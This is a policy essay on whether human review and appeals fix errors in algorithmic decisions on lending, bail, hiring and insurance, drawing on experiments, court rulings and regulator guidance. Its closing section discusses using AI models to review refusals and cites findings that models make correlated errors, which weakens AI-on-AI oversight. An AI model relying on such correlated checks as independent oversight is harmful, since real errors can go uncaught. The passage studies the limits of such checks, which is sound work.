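*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 require human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of them assume abilities that people mostly lack.

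According to the research Green reviews, people are poor judges of when an algorithm is wrong, rejecting accurate recommendations and accepting inaccurate ones. Police officers in London, for example, believed a facial recognition system's matches three times as often as the matches were right. Explanations of how an algorithm works often fail to help, and can make people trust it more even when it is mistaken. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green thinks the task itself is part of the problem, because an agency adopts an algorithm that predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to catch its errors.

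His other objection is that oversight can excuse a bad system. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and senior officials had chosen to use it. A bank could similarly defend a crude scorecard by pointing out that anyone it refuses can appeal.

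Green finds the same problem in the *Loomis* ruling, which let judges consult a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. He argues that there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and that if the score does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

He would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. If the algorithm omits something essential, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm.

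Green also criticizes appeals, noting that people must ask for a review after the harm has happened, that many will not know how, and that reviewers usually make matters worse when they override an algorithm. The last point is the weakest for appeals, because in most of the research he cites, nobody gave the reviewer a new fact. An employee who cannot tell from a credit file which defaults are misleading may still understand a hospital letter. Some staff also do well without new facts. Green acknowledges a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

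### Human overseers and biased recommendations

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people overseeing an AI would stop it from discriminating. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan.

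The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers paid each professional according to how an applicant that professional chose had performed. A third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those who saw grades which kind of AI had produced them.

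Participants were no less likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, than the fair one. They favoured women when deciding without AI, showed no such preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women and Italians with the generic AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

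Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, however, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a machine's advice, and note that most participants would have earned more by always following the AI. Participants therefore lost much of the benefit of the AI's predictions while still letting its bias affect their choices.

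In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals thought they could judge an applicant's particular situation better than the AI could. The experiment could not test this, because the AI and the participants saw the same few facts about each applicant and nobody could ask for more. The professionals also put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

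A University of Washington experiment on hiring had a similar result. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first alone and then with simulated AI suggestions, and that their choices followed the bias in the suggestions. One intervention reduced the bias by 13%. Only four of the candidates were qualified, and their credentials were equal, so participants who followed the AI were not overlooking a better candidate. An appeal would give reviewers a specific reason to disagree with the AI.

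*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from simulated parole decisions, in which fairness explanations made participants' decisions fairer across groups. Participants could have become fairer in this sense without noticing more of the facts that distinguish one prisoner from another.

### Bail judges who overrode the algorithm

The best evidence on overrides comes from bail, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to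 detain.

Judges who release more defendants will usually see more misconduct, so a simple count would be unfair to lenient judges. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of the 80 commit misconduct. If only 11 of the 80 defendants the algorithm scored as lowest risk would have done so, the algorithm chose better than the judge.

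The judge will have detained some of those 80 low-scoring defendants, so nobody knows how the detained ones would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this from the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift. Different judges therefore saw similar defendants, and some released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for defendants below that score against the misconduct rate among those released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this at different scores to estimate the algorithm's results at each judge's release rate.

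An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though that estimate is imprecise (standard error of 14 points).

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it at least as often as their colleagues did, and they treated the facts in its formula, such as earlier arrests, in much the same way. They seem to have done better because of how they used information outside the formula. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding whether to require money for release, while the other judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race.

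Court records support this explanation. The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted much. They were more lenient towards defendants whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to others, which did predict misconduct. They also overreacted to unrelated cases. After they heard one in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed.

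A bank or court would struggle to pick good reviewers from their CVs. Experience, political party and a law degree did not predict which judges did well, though former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. Past performance predicted more, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

The study is of limited use as evidence about appeals because the judges generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant. Most hearings lasted under five minutes, and the judge announced the decision by video link, so defendants had almost no chance to explain anything the report omitted. The law also required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which made an excuse irrelevant if it reduced blame but not risk. Still, the study shows that most of these judges used extra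 information badly, so an appeal won't necessarily help just because it gives the reviewer more information.

Other research is more favourable to human decision-makers. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which a risk tool's recommendations did not make a judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. Decisions based on the tool's score alone or made by a language model were less accurate than the judge's. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites a trial at Georgia State University, where an algorithm helped advisers decide which students needed support. Roughly two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context that the algorithm lacked. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges often override risk tools, but that evidence on when this improves decisions is limited.

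### Counting the mistakes an appeal removes and adds

Suppose a system makes 1,000 refusals, of which 50 are wrong. Thirty of the 50 people appeal, and the reviewer corrects 24 of their cases. Another 100 people appeal although the system refused them correctly, and 10 of them win. The number of wrong decisions falls from 50 to

50 − 24 + 10 = 36.

The appeals reduce the total number of mistakes by 14, to 36. Ten of these are new mistakes made on appeal. The other 26 are original mistakes that were never corrected, 20 because the person didn't appeal and six because the appeal failed.

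Mistakes are also more common among appeals than among refusals as a whole. Of the 1,000 refusals, 5% are wrong, but 30 of the 130 appeals, or 23%, concern a wrong refusal. Someone who reviews appeals will therefore find errors far more often than someone who spot-checks refusals, and has more reason to stay alert.

If the reviewer corrects a share *s* of the 30 wrong refusals and mistakenly reverses a share *f* of the 100 right ones, the number of mistakes falls by

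30*s* − 100*f*.

In the example, *s* is 80% and *f* is 10%. If *f* rose to 24%, the new errors would cancel the corrections, and the appeals would not reduce the total number of mistakes. Bad appeals outnumber good ones by more than three to one, so a rise of one percentage point in *f* cancels the gain from a rise of more than three points in *s*.

The value of the appeals also depends on what each error costs. The table compares four reviewers for loans and for medical treatment. The loan figures come from the earlier example, in which a correct reversal earns the lender €160 on average and a wrong one loses €430. For medical treatment, suppose that correcting a wrong denial prevents €5,000 of harm and that paying for unnecessary treatment wastes €2,000. Neither column includes the cost of the reviews.

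| Reviewer | Wrong refusals corrected, of 30 | Right refusals reversed, of 100 | Wrong decisions afterwards | Value for loans | Value for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (as above) | 24 | 10 | 36 | −€460 | €100,000 |
| Strict | 15 | 2 | 37 | €1,540 | €71,000 |
| Trusting | 27 | 30 | 53 | −€8,580 | €75,000 |
| Coin toss | 15 | 50 | 85 | −€19,100 | −€25,000 |

The careful reviewer leaves the fewest mistakes but still loses the lender money, because each bad loan costs more than a good one earns. A lender would prefer the strict reviewer, who rejects half of the appeals from people who were wrongly refused. In appeals over medical treatment, even the trusting reviewer does more good than the strict one, although she makes more new mistakes than she corrects. Insurers should therefore be more willing than lenders to grant doubtful appeals, if the purpose is to prevent harm to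 patients and not just to save money.

As in the earlier example, the lender would lose money on reviews at €40 each, whichever of the four it hired. All these results depend on invented error rates. No study described here measured how often reviewers correct wrong refusals after an applicant supplies a new fact, or how often they believe a false claim.

### What makes a review more than a formality

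In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on whether people had really taken part in Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers for suspected fraud. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków investigated each case by hand after the software detected possible fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, Uber had not shown that the team's review was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber also gave no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted after temporarily blocking their accounts.

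The court also refused to let Uber withhold relevant explanations as trade secrets, according to the EU agency Eurofound (2023). *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that three of the four drivers won on their requests for information. Although the case concerned human involvement before a decision rather than an appeal after it, a later review can be just as symbolic.

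A reviewer first needs the authority to change the result. The British regulator, the ICO, expects this, as does the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends stating the power to override in the employee's task description and protecting staff from reprisals if they halt a system they think is faulty. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a British case from 2020 in which people lacked this power. An algorithm gave about 40% of students lower exam grades than their teachers had predicted, and the exam regulator's external advisers could not change how it was applied.

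Reviewers who have formal authority to overrule a recommendation may still hesitate to do so, because they can be blamed for departing from it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In marginal cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks the recommendation changed the consequences judges could face for their decisions. A bank employee who approves a loan despite a low score may similarly worry about having to explain a default.

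Reviewers also need time. The EDPS checklist proposes a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during reviews. The five minutes planned for a benefits ruling in Nevada would hardly give a referee time to check a letter that contradicted the transcript.

A reviewer needs to see the data the system used, as the ICO also expects, to tell whether the system misread the case or just reached an unwelcome conclusion. WageIndicator reports that drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, went to the same Amsterdam court to ask about a "fraud probability score", among other things. The court treated calculating such scores as automated decision-making. A reviewer who saw only the score would know that the software had flagged a driver for possible fraud, but not why.

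The reviewer must also consider new evidence, because the file may not contain the important fact. The ICO wants companies to make such evidence quick and easy to submit. This condition matters most for extenuating circumstances, and Uber's evidence was weakest on it. Letting someone appear in person does not ensure that the reviewer listens to them, since the judge in the bail hearings had usually decided beforehand.

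The reviewer should also be independent of the first decision. For decisions with legal effects or a high impact, the EDPS checklist recommends that more than one person check the case independently, with a procedure for settling disagreements. The ICO's list of what a reviewer needs omits independence, perhaps because its guidance covers decisions that no person made. A reviewer of such a decision can still depend on the software. Green cites evidence that people make better use of an algorithm if they reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. A bank could do this by showing the reviewer the borrower's explanation and documents before the score.

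Independence includes freedom from outside pressure. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Public scrutiny made the judges defer more to the algorithm, but defendants' misconduct changed little, so the decisions were not noticeably better.

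A company can meet all five conditions on paper and still have poor reviewers. The ICO recommends monitoring how often reviewers change decisions, and warns that frequent reversals may reveal a fault in the system. Rare reversals are harder to interpret, because they could mean the system is accurate or reviewers approve whatever it does. The EDPS checklist suggests planting errors to see whether staff notice them. For appeals, a bank could give reviewers two versions of the same invented case, one with a hospital letter and one without, and check whether the letter changes their decision.

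ICO (2026), a draft assessment of the new British guidance, cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. What counts as meaningful is also unsettled, because ministers can make regulations on it under *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Data (Use and Access) Act. If they set the standard too low, a company could avoid the duty to offer a human review by having an employee glance at each refusal.

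## Other ways to bring missed circumstances to light

Even a good reviewer helps only people who appeal and know what to send. Institutions could instead look for missed circumstances before anyone appeals, or give people better evidence to appeal with. None of the methods in the table helps when a rule forbids the decision-maker to consider a fact, because the rule itself would have to change. The methods differ in how well they uncover the other three kinds of missed fact.

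| Method | Fact not recorded | Recorded but unused | Given only average weight | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking every applicant | Yes, if the form has room for it | Only if the lender acts on the answer | Only if the lender acts on the answer | Checking claims |
| Passing uncertain cases to a person | Only if the person asks | Yes, in the cases passed on | Yes, in the cases passed on | Staff time |
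| Letting people submit new evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Staff time |
| Counterfactual explanation | No | No | It can give a hint | Low for one, high for many |
| Rerunning the decision | No | It can expose the gap | It can expose the gap | A secure test system |
| AI-written appeal | Yes, if the person mentions it | Yes | Yes | Longer files to read |
| AI review of every refusal | No, unless it asks | Yes | Sometimes | Low per case |

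### Asking everyone at the start

A lender could ask everyone with a past default what caused it, offering a list of common causes and a space for others. The woman with the coerced debt could then explain her default without first finding out that she had a right to appeal.

But applicants will soon learn which answers help. Of the earlier 1,000 refused borrowers, 50 had defaulted because of a single illness. If 10% of the other 950 also claim to have been ill, 145 people make the claim and about 23 of them will default again. That rate, 15.7%, is well above the lender's 10% cut-off. A lender that could not tell true claims from false ones would have to refuse all 145.

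The lender therefore needs proof. Checking 145 claims at €40 each costs €5,800, and lending to the 50 applicants whose claims are true earns €8,000, so the lender keeps €2,200 if every check is correct. If the checker wrongly accepts five false claims, the losses on those loans take up nearly all of that €2,200. This is still better than the earlier appeal system, which lost money at the same cost per review, partly because only half of the people with a good case appealed.

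Asking everyone also leads people to disclose illness or abuse when the lender would have approved them anyway. The lender can avoid this by asking only the applicants it is about to refuse because of their score.

A lender can also show applicants the data it holds about them before it decides. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records wrongly show her debts as too high for her income. They argue that the bank could find such errors most easily by asking her to confirm her record. They go too far in saying that this guarantees the bank will find every error, since applicants can overlook mistakes and have no reason to report those in their favour. Confirmation also won't help someone whose record is accurate but incomplete.

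### Passing uncertain cases to a person

The simplest way to divide cases between software and staff is to set a confidence threshold. Some banks already do this by referring applications close to the cut-off. If the cut-off is an estimated risk of 10%, the software might approve everyone below 7%, refuse everyone above 13% and pass the rest to an underwriter.

A more elaborate method, learning to defer, trains the system to predict which cases a person will judge more accurately than the model. The system learns this from past cases, each with the recorded facts, the person's judgment and the eventual outcome, though lenders have no such outcome for applicants they refused. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) has the system refer a new case to an expert if the expected reduction in loss exceeds the expert's fee.

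Both methods use the recorded data to choose cases, so they fail when the important fact is missing from it. In the example, the model puts all 1,000 borrowers at 20%, far outside the band, and refuses the 50 who had been ill along with the other 950. Widening the band to include the 50 would send all 1,000 to an underwriter, which would cost €40,000 and earn at most €8,000.

Passing the right case to a human may not be enough either. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) describes a task with four equally likely answers that depend on two yes-or-no facts. The machine knows one fact and the human expert knows the other, so each can narrow the answer to two possibilities and is right half the time. However the system divides the cases between them, its accuracy stays at 50%. If the expert tells the machine the missing fact, accuracy rises to 100%.

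One proposal is to train two models, one that uses only the standard data and one that also uses information from an expert. The system requests the expert's input in the cases where it is expected to improve the prediction most, up to a fixed limit. This could be useful in medicine, where a standard score for stomach and bowel bleeding leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which doctors do consider.

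Asking people about their circumstances can reveal unrecorded facts, but the system still has to estimate from existing data when asking is worthwhile. In the lending example, 5% of the borrowers had been ill, and approving one of them earns €160, so asking is worth an average of €8 per borrower (0.05 × €160). The lender would not pay an underwriter €40 to ask, but it could afford to ask automatically and then check any claim of illness.

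### Evidence that should overturn a decision

Several proposals from 2026 concern what people need to win a challenge. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, hold institutions to their own standards. If a bank accepts a certain level of risk, it should reverse a refusal when the evidence puts the applicant within that level. They name three types of evidence that can do this:

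- Equally good models disagree about the person.
- The system used wrong data about the person.
- The system neglected overruling evidence, meaning further facts that would have changed the decision.

Models can disagree because developers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers a model starts from. Suppose 100 equally good models assess one applicant, and 70 refuse her while 30 accept. Whichever answer the data support, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a bank that picked one at random ran at least a 30% risk of misjudging her. Such disagreement is a good reason to review the decision, although the 30 models that accepted her may be wrong. Comparing models doesn't help when they all lack the same fact. All 100 could refuse the woman with the coerced debt, because they all use the same file.

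The woman needs overruling evidence. In the paper's example, a professor accuses a student of cheating, and the student produces drafts, handwritten notes or a version history to show that she wrote the text herself. The woman's bank statements and police report likewise overrule the refusal if they bring her estimated risk of default below the bank's cut-off.

Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that using additional evidence never increases the expected number of mistakes, provided the probability estimates are perfect. This holds for the number of mistakes only when the cut-off is 50%. At other cut-offs, the expected harm from mistakes does not rise, provided the cut-off reflects how harmful each kind of mistake is.

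A bank does not have perfect estimates. It has a model for credit files but none for credit files plus police reports, so Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the woman must explain why her evidence changes the risk and then negotiate with the bank. The proof also assumes that the decision-maker sees the evidence whether it helps or hurts the applicant, but applicants choose what to send. A borrower may submit a letter about his recovery and withhold one about his relapse. The paper assumes that both sides want the right answer and leaves disputes in which they don't to future research.

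The proposal would also mean more work for institutions, which would have to train several models, show people their data and read what they send in. The paper's response is that it may be questionable whether an institution that cannot support a real challenge should automate the decision at all.

### How far a counterfactual explanation helps

A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant what would have changed the result, for example "you would have been approved if your income had been €5,000 higher". Lenders can produce one cheaply, and applicants can easily understand it.

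Freiesleben and colleagues argue that telling someone what would have changed a decision proves very little about whether the decision was wrong. Suppose a bank refuses a man a loan and tells him that €10 more income a month would have been enough. If two people that similar should get the same decision, the bank's model must be wrong about one of them. But the model's mistake may be accepting the person with the higher income, in which case the bank was right to refuse the man.

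Huang and Grote set a lower standard, asking only whether the explanation gives someone enough to demand a review. They discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after personality tests. If he learned that a better test score would have got him an interview, he could begin to build a case. He would still need to show that his condition had lowered the score and was irrelevant to the work, perhaps with reports from earlier jobs.

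Their invented patient Yaojun has something closer to an extenuating circumstance. A model predicts that he is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan. Vegans often get too little iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much. He can argue that the usual pattern does not apply to him, but only if he understands both the diet and the disease. Even then, his argument is weaker than it sounds, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness. A reviewer without medical training could easily miss this and accept the argument.

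Many counterfactuals are usually true at once, so an institution can choose one that gives the applicant nothing to object to. Checking them all quickly becomes impractical as the number of traits grows. Someone who suspects that some combination of ten yes-or-no traits counted against her would have to test 1,023 combinations.

Huang and Grote would let people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the subject and the system. They admit this raises costs, may expose private data or business secrets, and could help people manipulate the result. For extenuating circumstances, the case worker may be more useful than the questions. A counterfactual question can change only the fields the model has, so the woman with the coerced debt could learn that her default was decisive but not that its cause should matter. A case worker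 could ask her why she borrowed the money.

### A right to rerun the decision

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes a similar right to test a decision with altered inputs. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could ask for access to a test version of the system and submit up to 50 variations. If a change that should not matter had a large effect, the institution would have to justify it.

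Stewart's main example is Maria, a 58-year-old job applicant who scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, which suggests that the system penalises her for her age.

Stewart bases another example on a real lawsuit against SafeRent, a company that screens tenants. SafeRent counted past evictions against applicants without distinguishing between cases where the tenant was at fault and cases where the landlord was retaliating. In the example, an applicant removes the eviction from her file and sees her ranking rise by 35 percentile points, then changes the type of eviction and sees no effect. She would have evidence within days that the system ignored the reason for the eviction, whereas the real plaintiff had to obtain it through litigation.

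The test would show that the reason made no difference, but not that it should have made one. SafeRent could reply that even tenants whose landlords had retaliated against them were more likely to miss rent, and the applicant would have no data to dispute this.

To support the proposal, Stewart analysed 168 legal disputes over algorithms. In the disputes that had ended, people who obtained evidence about how the system behaved succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, compared with 1 of 11 for people who obtained none. Stewart warns that this difference almost certainly reflects which cases reached a court or regulator, since lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove and people with strong cases may get access to evidence more easily. Stewart also classified the cases alone.

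Both companies and applicants could abuse a right to test. A company could program its system to behave better during tests, as some carmakers did with emissions. Applicants like the options trader who invented three years of experience could use the 50 attempts to find out which lies work. Stewart would require people to test fraud detection systems through licensed representatives, and brokers' approval systems would need a similar safeguard.

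### Appeals written by AI

Many people never appeal because they don't know how to begin, and software can now write the letter for them. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* describes two such services. Claimable charges American patients $50 per case and covers 28 conditions and 90 treatments, while Counterforce Health, a non-profit, does similar work for free. Claimable says about three in four of its users get their denials reversed. Like the official reversal rates, this figure covers only people who chose to appeal, and it does not show how many would have won with a letter they wrote themselves.

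Potter (2026), in *When Insurance Says No, Some Patients Are Going Straight to the Top*, describes an 11-page appeal that Donald Grant prepared with Claimable's help after UnitedHealthcare refused to cover his chosen spinal surgeon at the in-network rate. In it, Grant demanded his complete claim file and a named specialist with no connection to the original denial. Potter reports that Grant got his approval. But he had emailed the appeal to the parent company's chief executive and copied in politicians and journalists, which may have helped more than the appeal's legal references.

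Easier appeals mean more work for the people who read them. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, expects 228,600 new complaints this financial year, 15% more than it budgeted for. According to LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman*, the service attributes the rise partly to consumers' use of AI. The service says AI can help people explain their concerns, but that long or inaccurate submissions take more work to handle.

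South Africa's National Financial Ombud has received complaints of 150 to 200 pages, some citing court cases that do not exist, according to The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud's desk*. When asked how many complainants had improved their chances by using AI, the ombud's head, Reana Steyn, answered "none, as far as I am aware", according to iAfrica's *South Africa's Financial Ombudsman Warns Against AI-Generated Complaints Filled With False Citations*. This is only her impression, and staff may not notice AI use in a short, accurate letter.

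Long submissions are a particular problem for extenuating circumstances, because a reviewer can miss one sentence about an illness among pages of legal argument. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that British public bodies are considering word limits and template forms. A form with fields for what happened, when it ended and what documents prove it would suit these cases well. A strict word limit alone could exclude someone with a complicated story.

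### Appeals judged by AI

A lender could have a second model check every refusal, which would help people who never appeal. The best language models could probably catch many recorded facts that a scorecard ignores, given how well they recognised mitigation in the Chinese judgments.

A second model is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each misses 10 of 100 recorded threats. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only about one of the 100, but if their mistakes are identical, both will miss the same 10.

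Models from different companies can make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Overlapping training data is one possible reason. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so using a more capable model as a reviewer may not make the review more independent. Neither study tested appeals, and models may differ more when they weigh extenuating circumstances such as a threat or an illness.

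Even two completely independent models will miss a fact that is in neither the file nor the appeal. A lender could find such facts by using a model to contact each refused borrower and ask why the payments had stopped. Someone would still have to check the answers, and if the model also made the final decision, the borrower would not get the human intervention that European law requires.
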